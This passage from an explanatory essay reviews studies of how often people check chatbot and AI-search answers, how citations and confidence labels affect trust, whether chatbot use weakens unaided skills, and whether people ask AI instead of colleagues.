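Companies have released better models since, but these error rates also understate how often chatbots make mistakes when people ask about the news as they normally do. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a one-day test, accuracy fell by 11% to 13% for the best systems and by 16% to 17% on average. The chatbots did far worse when a question contained a false detail, as it might if the user had misremembered a headline. They answered only 19% to 70% of these questions correctly, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Users who aren't sure of the facts in their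 question therefore have more reason to check the answer than the chatbot's usual accuracy suggests.

Users rarely know how likely a chatbot is to be wrong about their own question, and they tend to underestimate the chance, since AI advice makes people more confident even when the advice is wrong. The effort needed to check an answer also varies. Reading a dose off a packet takes seconds, but checking a summary of a 40-page contract means reading the contract, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

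### What people say they do

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Only 14 said they always checked the answers, and 39 said they never did. The other 947 checked some of the time. They mostly looked for more information online, reviewed the sources the chatbot gave, or read what other people had said about the topic. They were least likely to compare several chatbots or to ask the chatbot how confident it was.

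Most of them had reason to check, because 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. When asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before telling others, and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that checking takes too much time. In one of eight longer interviews, a user said she would click on a source, but probably not when she was in a rush, because it meant extra work.

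*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, most of them students in computing or engineering, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. When asked which kinds of output they always check, 68.0% named facts, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. It makes sense to check facts more often than creative ideas, because an idea for a birthday party can't be wrong in the way a historical date can.

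These self-reports may overstate how much people check, since most people know they should. "Some of the time" could also describe both someone who checks half of a chatbot's answers and someone who checks one every few months. Other researchers have therefore recorded what people do instead of asking them.

### Searches that end without a click

Google places many of its AI summaries above links to other websites, so researchers can see whether people who get a summary go on to open those sites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment in which 1,065 Americans used Google for two weeks in early 2026 with a browser extension installed. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed the summaries and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.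 Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, the summary reduced clicks to other sites by 39.8% and increased the number of searches with no click by 34.5%, according to the latest figures from Agarwal and Sen. In their earlier draft, where the effects were slightly smaller, people who saw the summary made 0.38 clicks to other sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary the extension had removed. Those who saw the summary made no such click on 72% of searches, compared with 54% for the other group. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

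The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page. When a summary was on the page, people who felt comfortable with AI tools made about 0.28 fewer clicks per search, compared with about 0.15 fewer for other people.

Summaries didn't make people any happier with their searches. At the end of the study, both groups gave nearly the same ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen didn't measure whether either group ended up with more correct answers.

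People in AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google across all searches, and they were less satisfied. But many removed the extension or found a way around it, so the people who stayed may not be typical.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier observational study, found a similar pattern in 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

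Pew's comparison is weaker evidence that summaries caused the difference in clicks, because Google was more likely to show them for some kinds of search. A summary appeared for 53% of searches of ten words or more, but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types a full question may need just a sentence in reply, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website. Some of the difference in clicks might therefore have existed without summaries. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw summaries.

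### Why a missing click is weak evidence of a missing check

People may leave a search without clicking a link for reasons other than believing the summary. Even with the summaries removed, 54% of the affected searches ended without a click to another site. Those users may have found what they needed in the few lines of text that Google shows under each link, or given up.

Many of the clicks that disappeared were probably never checks. A person who sees no summary has to open a page to get an answer, while a person who sees one may get the answer there and leave. Either way, they have read one source and haven't compared it with another.

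People can also check a summary without clicking. They may already know roughly what the answer should be, compare the summary with the text under the links below it, ask someone in the room or read the medicine packet. The extension couldn't record any of this. Some people also had no good reason to check, such as the person who wanted to know when a film came out.

Clicking a link doesn't necessarily mean checking the summary. The user may want to buy something or read more about the subject, or may open one of the pages the summary was based on and find the same mistake there. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw a summary went on to another site in only 28% of searches, so they checked at most 28% of the summaries by following a link from that page.

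### Answers that were wrong half of the time

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a better test, in which people could check a chatbot's answers wherever they liked. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. The page showed a chatbot's answer to each question, with links, and the researchers had arranged for three of the six answers to be wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search for the question, or use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

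Most participants checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. They were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and which question they were answering made almost no difference. People who always check waste effort on correct answers, while people who never check miss every error they don't recognise at once. But all six questions were trivia with the same small reward, so participants had little reason to treat them differently. The experiment doesn't show whether the 63 people who never checked would also skip checking an answer about their medicine.

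Participants probably checked more than people normally do, because they were in a study and had a search button in front of them. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who had given the chatbot's answer to all six questions and finished in under five minutes, which removed some of the people who checked least. Others may have dropped out because they didn't want an extension to track them.

Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from links the chatbot supplied. When people did check, they nearly always went to a source they had found themselves.

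#### A friendly chatbot

Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the other half got the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. In the statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's wrong answer.

Warmth increased agreement with right answers by almost as much as with wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues stress that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but the effect on right answers only just missed the usual threshold. The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people agree more in general, which is harmful when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people checked. It also had no clear effect on how many questions they got right, perhaps partly because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the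 chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

#### Asking another AI

People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summary, got more questions right, but the number of ordinary websites they visited made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI could be an alternative to web search, because chatbots can combine many sources quickly.

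Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt that consulting more AIs made people more accurate. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than people who used fewer, but a given person did no better on questions where they used more than usual. If a second AI had supplied the right answers, people should have done better on those questions. People who consult several AIs may simply be better at this kind of task.

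The choice of questions also put web search at a disadvantage. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which Wikipedia also ranked above Colombia. Someone who checked Wikipedia would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Web search would do much better on the many questions for which the first few results are right.

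A second chatbot is a useful check only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Two chatbots that read the same misleading page may agree on the wrong answer. Asking the same chatbot again is usually worse. When lawyers asked ChatGPT whether cases it had invented were real, it said they were.

### Whether people who trust a chatbot check less

The evidence is mixed on whether people who trust chatbots more check them less. In Yazan's experiment, people who reported more trust in chatbots were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. But Pyae found no association between trust and checking among the 153 frequent users. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means that checking always falls as trust rises.

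Pyae's result doesn't rule out a weak relationship between trust and checking. The survey measured each with a single statement, so the answers are imprecise, and participants were reporting their own habits. After Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every item, the correlation was −0.12, which is still small enough to be due to chance.

Yazan and colleagues recorded behaviour, which is stronger evidence of how much people checked. But they asked about trust only at the end, after the chatbot had been wrong on half of the questions. People who had looked elsewhere were more likely to have noticed the errors, which may have lowered their trust. So low trust in an unreliable chatbot could be a result of checking as well as a reason for it.

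People can reasonably trust a chatbot highly and still check it. Believing that it is accurate lowers p in the formula but leaves L unchanged, so the user with the blood thinner should check even if they expect the chatbot to be right 99% of the time. Someone may also trust a chatbot because they have checked it often and found few mistakes. Pyae describes checking as a routine compatible with trust. Routine checking is a better aim than general suspicion, which would lead people to reject right answers too.

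### What citations do

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) tested how often people use the references chatbots provide. Twelve undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots and judged how accurate the answers were. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were below 25% for every chatbot, and were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were poor.

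Twelve students are too few for exact figures, and a person can read a source's name without hovering over it. But the students' only task was to judge accuracy, so people with other things to do may well open fewer references.

Citations can also reassure people who never open them. One of Warren's interviewees said a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research". Another wanted at least ten good sources with an answer. Few people would open ten links, so most of the links could only make the answer look well supported.

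If chatbots are right more often when they give a source, this reassurance has some basis. But one interviewee had followed links from chatbots to websites that didn't exist.

People who do open the sources seem to benefit. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment led by Sunnie Kim in which participants who checked an AI's sources became better at telling when they could rely on its answer, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

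Opening the cited page catches some mistakes better than others. A reader who looks there for a chatbot's statement can discover that the source doesn't adequately support it. Suzgun and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, in medicine, this may be true of 30% to 50% of the individual statements in AI answers.

The mistakes in their own news test were mostly of a different kind. More than 70% happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right report, it nearly always answered correctly. One question asked which city was hosting the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. A chatbot that found a report about the first round could summarise it faithfully and still name the wrong city. The linked page would agree with the answer, so to notice the mistake the user would have to read closely enough to see which round the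 report was about, or search for another report.

The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, where they got 79% of questions right, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Their Hindi answers cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A Hindi speaker who doesn't read English would have trouble using such a citation.

### Labels that show confidence or sources

Since people open so few links, companies could instead show next to each answer how much to rely on it. Warren and colleagues tested several of these features, which they call factuality indicators, with 5,151 American chatbot users in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose of labetalol.

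Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons, a confidence label (high or low), a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at 3.63. Confidence indicators had about the same effect, even though they carried no information about whether an answer was right. Answers marked high confidence were rated 3.77 on average, and those marked low confidence 3.62.

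The type of indicator made only small differences, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust then depended mostly on the answer's correctness, and it fell more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. People rated the medical answers lower for accuracy and trust than the others, whichever indicator they saw.

The confidence scores in the experiment were unrelated to accuracy, so it can't show whether scores that reflected accuracy would help. Participants also couldn't click on anything or look anything up, and they had no decision to make. But the small effects suggest that companies shouldn't expect much from a label alone.

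Interviewees also disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, saying, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". If many users think this way, a high score will lead them to skip checks they would otherwise make.

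### Showing the evidence for each claim

A link to a whole web page leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches the evidence to each claim. The system analyses records of what visitors do on a shopping website. If the chatbot says that 31.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa put something in their basket but left before the checkout, the user can move the cursor over the number to see how the system calculated it. It subtracted the 36% who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in their basket.

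In their second experiment, 90 people judged ten such claims, four of which were wrong. A third of the people saw only the claims, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw the linked evidence. They rated each claim from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| What people saw | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
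| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked evidence | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims couldn't check them, and they rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones. People with linked evidence distinguished right claims from wrong ones very well, but the system had already marked the errors in red. Their result therefore shows that people accept a correction when the system points it out, but it is little evidence of whether they would have found the error themselves. The code was a better test of that because the errors weren't marked in it. People with code rated the wrong claims well below the right ones, but on average they were undecided about whether the wrong claims were accurate.

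In an earlier experiment with another 90 people, all the claims were correct. Linked evidence raised the average rating to 2.55, from 0.93 for claims alone. Law and colleagues didn't test wrong claims that had linked evidence but no red marks. If the system failed to flag its own mistake, the neat display might reassure users as an unopened citation does.

Even so, showing the evidence next to the claim makes checking faster. Warren's interviewees wanted something similar for ordinary answers, with the relevant passage from the source quoted beside each claim. If reading the passage takes five seconds instead of two minutes, the check costs about 2 cents instead of 50. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and the check catches every error, checking would then be worth doing whenever a mistake costs more than about 42 cents, instead of $10. But the chatbot would choose the page that the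 passage came from, so the passage would rarely reveal that it was the wrong page. Someone asking about a blood thinner should still read the leaflet or call the pharmacist.

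## What repeated use does to unaided judgement

Checking catches wrong answers, but it doesn't replace the practice of working answers out. A pharmacy assistant who asks a chatbot which cold remedies contain paracetamol, and then checks every packet, will serve customers safely, but after a year of this might not be able to manage without the chatbot.

### Three effects and the evidence each needs

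The worry that AI weakens people's judgement usually combines three claims:

- **People do worse while they use a faulty tool.** Testing this takes a comparison group without a chatbot, as in Shaw and Nave's single-session experiments on cognitive surrender. Such a comparison can't show what happens once the tool is gone.
- **People do worse alone after using the tool.** Here researchers have to take the chatbot away and give everyone the same test, including a control group that did the same work without AI. A test some weeks later is better than an immediate one, because tiredness or annoyance at losing the tool can also lower scores.
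- **People change when they ask.** This takes records of the same people over months, during which they are free not to ask. To show that the chatbot caused the change, researchers also have to assign people to different chatbots, or to none, at random.

People's scores on a task with AI are a poor guide to how well they do it without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a study of logic puzzles that people's results with AI consistently overestimated their later results alone.

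Students who score below a control group when working without AI may never have learned the skill, while an experienced doctor who does worse without it than before may have lost the skill. Most of the evidence is about people who were still learning.

### The studies that started the debate

In the best-known study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab (2025) recorded the electrical activity of people's brains as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

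Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) set out the study's weaknesses in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Fifty-four people, 18 per group, wrote essays in three sessions. Only 18 completed the fourth, in which ChatGPT users wrote alone and people who had written without tools got ChatGPT. This session tests unaided performance, but it reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity may have affected the results. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They add that weaker brain connectivity needn't mean less thinking, and that reciting a sentence from an essay is a poor test of understanding it. The original paper also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

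In a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that such answers describe people's experiences and don't demonstrate a loss of skill. Less effort may also be sensible if the task has become easier. A separate 2025 survey of 666 people found lower critical-thinking scores among frequent AI users, but *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that a survey taken at one time can't establish causation. For example, people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

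The school mathematics trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) is much stronger evidence, because it randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those who practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group in practice but 17% lower in an exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions, which avoided most of the harm. The trial covered only one school subject, and although it shows that students learned less, it doesn't show that they lost anything they already knew.

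### A month of judging news stories

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer much as in the experiments on conspiracy theories, and judged them again. At the end of each session, they judged new items without the chatbot.

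With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. Accuracy on new items that people judged alone was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Both figures appear as percentages in the paper's summary, which could mislead, because a fall from 75% to 60% is 15 percentage points but 20% of the original accuracy. Each session had four new items, so a fall of 15.3 points means that each person judged about 0.6 fewer items correctly on average. The fall came almost entirely from fake items, which people increasingly took for real.

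The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the fall was probably between 7 and 24 points. But Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group judging news for a month without a chatbot. People may have become bored, or the items in week 4 may have been harder.

The scores from the start of each session are a better test of lasting harm. Before talking to the chatbot in week 4, people were 6.8 points less accurate than before their first conversation, with a margin of error from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. If a month of use had reduced their skill, these scores should have shown a clear drop. Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence or tiredness within a session explains part of the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

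A sample of 67 is big enough to detect a large change but too small to rule out a modest one. It may also be unrepresentative, since 28 of the 105 people recruited dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for inattention. The study gives good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to spot fakes, but much weaker reason to think that the conversations did lasting damage. Some participants felt they had learned a lot. Eighteen of the 67 went from scepticism to confidence in the chatbot, including one who said by week 4 that it had taught them to compare sources.

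### Trials that took the chatbot away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a control group, which Rani's study lacked. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

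That gap probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed weak students from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had copied the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. In the third, on reading comprehension, it was 76% against 89%.

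After the second experiment, people reported how they had used the chatbot:

| Group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no chatbot | 77% | 7% |
| Asked mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had the chatbot but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |

The groups had done about equally well on the first test, so the people who asked for answers weren't obviously weaker to begin with. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and someone who wants to finish quickly may both ask for answers and give up on hard problems. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they lost little by skipping problems. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use, so we don't know whether the effect lasted until the next day or would grow over a year.

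Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half of the lab sessions allowed AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may have inflated that result, but none did in the second session.

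How students used ChatGPT seemed to matter here too. The few who had it do the work for them, probably fewer than ten people, handed in much better essays than the control group, but their advantage had disappeared when they wrote alone a week later. Students who had mainly asked for explanations kept most of their lead on the test.

Time explains some of the disagreement between trials. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and students who saved effort on writing spent more of that time reading and searching. At home, students can stop when the homework is done. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of answers on a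 commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and links AI to both shorter study time and weaker knowledge. This study is observational, but it covers how students behave outside experiments.

Several other results fall between clear harm and clear benefit:

- In a university course on mathematical proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that students randomly given early access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the exam without AI, they averaged 70.0, compared with 71.5 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.
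- Among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library, those with AI later scored about 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without. Programmers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work.
- In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the gains from using AI carried over to an exercise without it. The exercise followed immediately, so it can't show whether people had acquired a lasting skill.

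Contractor and Reyes calculate that AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. Many of those studies tested systems adapted for teaching, so the average does not measure the effect of ordinary chatbots.

The largest trial, reported by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, also used adapted systems. The researchers studied 7,200 students over three semesters, randomly assigning classes to start using AI tools designed by their own instructors either immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to slightly above the 60th percentile. The margin of error for the lower estimate runs from almost zero to half a standard deviation. Students in the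 waiting classes could presumably still use ChatGPT at home, so the trial mainly shows what a well-planned tool adds to a course.

There is much less evidence about people who already have a skill. The most worrying comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After several centres introduced AI that helps to find these growths, doctors working without it detected them in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. It is plausible that the doctors lost skill through disuse, but they were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

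### Asking a chatbot to settle personal questions

None of these trials shows whether people gradually ask chatbots about more things, or ask for more. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied this for subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. They say that people use a model as an oracle when they ask it to make the judgement for them. For example, asking whether a text message means that a friend is upset is an oracle request, but asking for several ways to read the message is not. The same distinction applies to judging whether someone behaved badly, choosing what to do, and writing a message.

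The definition of an oracle request is broad enough to include asking a chatbot to write a text saying that one can't come to dinner, although the user has already decided not to go. The writing category is therefore weaker evidence of surrendered judgement than the other three.

Another model sorted about 68,000 public prompts into these categories. The paper describes a rise from 2023 to 2026, but the public prompts can't establish it because most date from February 2023 to May 2024 and the rest come from a separate group of users in 2026. In the earlier period, requests to interpret people and to judge behaviour made up a growing share of personal questions, but only requests to interpret people also grew clearly as a share of all prompts.

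The evidence for a longer rise comes from 52 Americans who let researchers analyse 140,834 messages they sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily, especially requests for decisions and interpretations, while requests for a range of options became less common. The 52 were a small part of the 932 people who began the recruitment survey, and all of them already used chatbots regularly for personal matters. The models also improved greatly over the period, so people may have asked for more decisions because they were getting better advice.

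Only 12 of the 52 users correctly named their most frequent kind of request, and 35 expressed surprise when they saw the analysis. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought they used it about the right amount. Nineteen planned to hand over fewer judgements to AI, but the researchers didn't follow up to check whether they did.

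People can also ask a chatbot for a decision without following it. Cheng and colleagues mention research on coin tosses, in which people's reaction to the result reveals what they already wanted. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to resign and is disappointed by "yes" has likewise learned that they wanted to stay. The messages show how people asked, but not what they did next or whether they had become worse at deciding alone.

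Two experiments give some evidence of what causes the habit. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people to talk to an agreeing, challenging or balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeing chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but the share grew over the three weeks with the agreeing chatbot.

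In a new experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were facing. Oracle requests, which ask for a verdict, made up 20.0% of their messages when they knew they were talking to an AI and 11.1% when they thought they were talking to another participant. The supposed participant was a model playing a person, and its style may have discouraged such requests. Still, the result suggests that people often ask a chatbot for a verdict where they would talk the matter through with a person.

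### Chatbots that make the user reason first

One possible remedy, based on Bastani's hint-giving tutor, is for the chatbot to ask for an attempt, look for the weak step and respond with a hint or a question. The user then gets the practice that a finished answer would take away. Liu and colleagues add that people who never try alone don't find out what they can do, and may give up sooner as a result.

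Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned people to be steered towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, including Bastani's, steering people away from ready-made answers raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, people learned no more from an AI tutor with built-in guidance than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written advice made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. The experiments compared guided with less guided use of AI, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean people learned more than they would have without AI.

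Most instructors in Li's trial also made students try a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. This may be why the tools worked, but the classes combined so many features that Li and colleagues can't say which ones helped.

The chatbot can also leave the whole task to the user and only give feedback. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measured skills, a very large effect.

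A chatbot that teaches well may even match a human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI or human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors chose what to teach, wrote the practice problems and taught with only light instructions from the researchers. But the analysis left out incomplete sessions and students who made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs, whom a teacher also has to deal with.

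Telling a chatbot to be Socratic isn't enough to make it ask good questions. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4o teach simulated students about faulty arguments. In 53% of the conversations, it never explicitly challenged the student. They then built a tutor that divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption connecting the two. The tutor asks for evidence if it is missing, questions the assumption if it is missing or unclear, and offers a counterargument only once the student's argument is complete. For example, if a student says that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in a scandal, the tutor can ask for evidence that the friend's conduct affected the candidate's work. It also keeps a list of earlier points of disagreement, so that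 a student can't simply repeat an example.

Twenty people who tried this tutor rated it above ordinary chatbots. The tutor is meant to help people spot faulty arguments on their own, but Shi and colleagues didn't report whether the participants could do so afterwards. Ratings are a weak substitute for that result, given how many of Rani's participants felt they were learning.

Rani's conversations seem to offer more direct support. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation but better on fake items afterwards. But with 21 kinds of conversational behaviour examined, a result this weak could easily have arisen by chance. Guiding questions were even more strongly associated with people's accuracy before the conversation, so the chatbot may have asked better judges more questions.

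Cheng and colleagues found that a model gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. But when 200 people compared ordinary answers with answers from models retrained to give fewer verdicts, they preferred the ordinary ones, except when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Training models on user approval, which can increase sycophancy, may therefore also discourage answers with fewer verdicts.

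A teacher can require students to try a problem themselves first and then set an exam without AI, but an adult at home can always demand the answer or open another chatbot. Adults can still get some of the benefit by writing down their own answer before asking, then looking for where the chatbot's answer differs. This is worth doing mainly for skills they want to keep. Someone who needs to know at midnight whether another tablet is safe should get the dosing information straight away, but a pharmacy assistant who will face the same question tomorrow has good reason to try answering it first.

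## What happens to the exchanges between people that chatbots replace

A pharmacy assistant who works out an answer alone and then checks it with a chatbot stays in practice, but the colleague at the next counter never hears the question. Other people lose nothing if chatbots only answer questions that would otherwise have gone unasked, but if chatbots replace conversations, colleagues may lose something too, as may strangers who might have read the answer.

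### Whether people ask each other less

In June and July 2026, MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed nearly 22,500 adults in ten regions. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of employees who regularly use AI now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. In addition, 59% ask colleagues for a second opinion less often, and 48% have fewer spontaneous conversations at work.

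The 74% figure doesn't measure how many questions people redirected. Someone who redirects one question a month and someone who redirects all of them could both say yes. MyIQ says its findings don't establish that AI use directly weakens relationships at work.

Other surveys differ widely on how often people turn to AI first. *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (MindLounge, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 669 American workers by Clutch, a marketplace for business services. In that survey, 45% took a work question to AI first, 16% to a co-worker and 9% to a manager. *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* (Dobson, 2026) reports an Australian survey of 1,068 employees in which only one in seven asked AI first and 42% still went to a manager or colleague. Clutch surveyed only people who use AI regularly, which probably explains much of the gap. The Australian survey also let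 people answer that it depended on the task, and 44% did.

The same workers often say they collaborate as much as ever. In the Clutch survey, 57% said AI had created silos on their teams, but 90% said they worked with colleagues at least as much as before. Gallup found that most frequent users saw no change in collaboration (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Yet half of the employees in Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* said they had chosen AI tools over collaborating with peers or supervisors.

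These answers may conflict less than they seem, because people with a chatbot may ask more questions overall. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One said they now asked far more questions, but took 80% to 90% of them to Claude. If that person used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 50 questions a week, colleagues still get 5 to 10 of them. About half of those interviewed reported no change in how their team worked together, while others said they dealt with colleagues less. The respondents work for the company that makes Claude, and they didn't answer anonymously. The models they used were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

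A survey of 1,500 young adults, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, seems to suggest the opposite of MyIQ's. Those who used chatbots for mental health support were more likely than others to talk to friends and family about some issues, but no more likely to seek professional help.

Chatbots may have encouraged those conversations, for instance by helping someone work out what to say to a parent. But people who are having a hard time have more reason to talk to everyone, including chatbots. Suppose 800 of 1,000 young adults who use chatbots for support are having a hard time, compared with 200 of 1,000 who don't use them. Suppose also that using a chatbot lowers the share who confide in a friend from 70% to 60% among those having a hard time and from 30% to 20% among the rest. Then 520 of the users confide in a friend, compared with 380 of the non-users. In this example, users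 are more likely than non-users to confide in a friend, even though using a chatbot makes each of them less likely to do so.

The result on professional help is just as ambiguous. If the users were in more distress, we would expect more of them to see a professional, so finding no difference could mean that chatbots kept some of them from seeking help. It could also mean that therapy was too expensive or waiting lists were too long.

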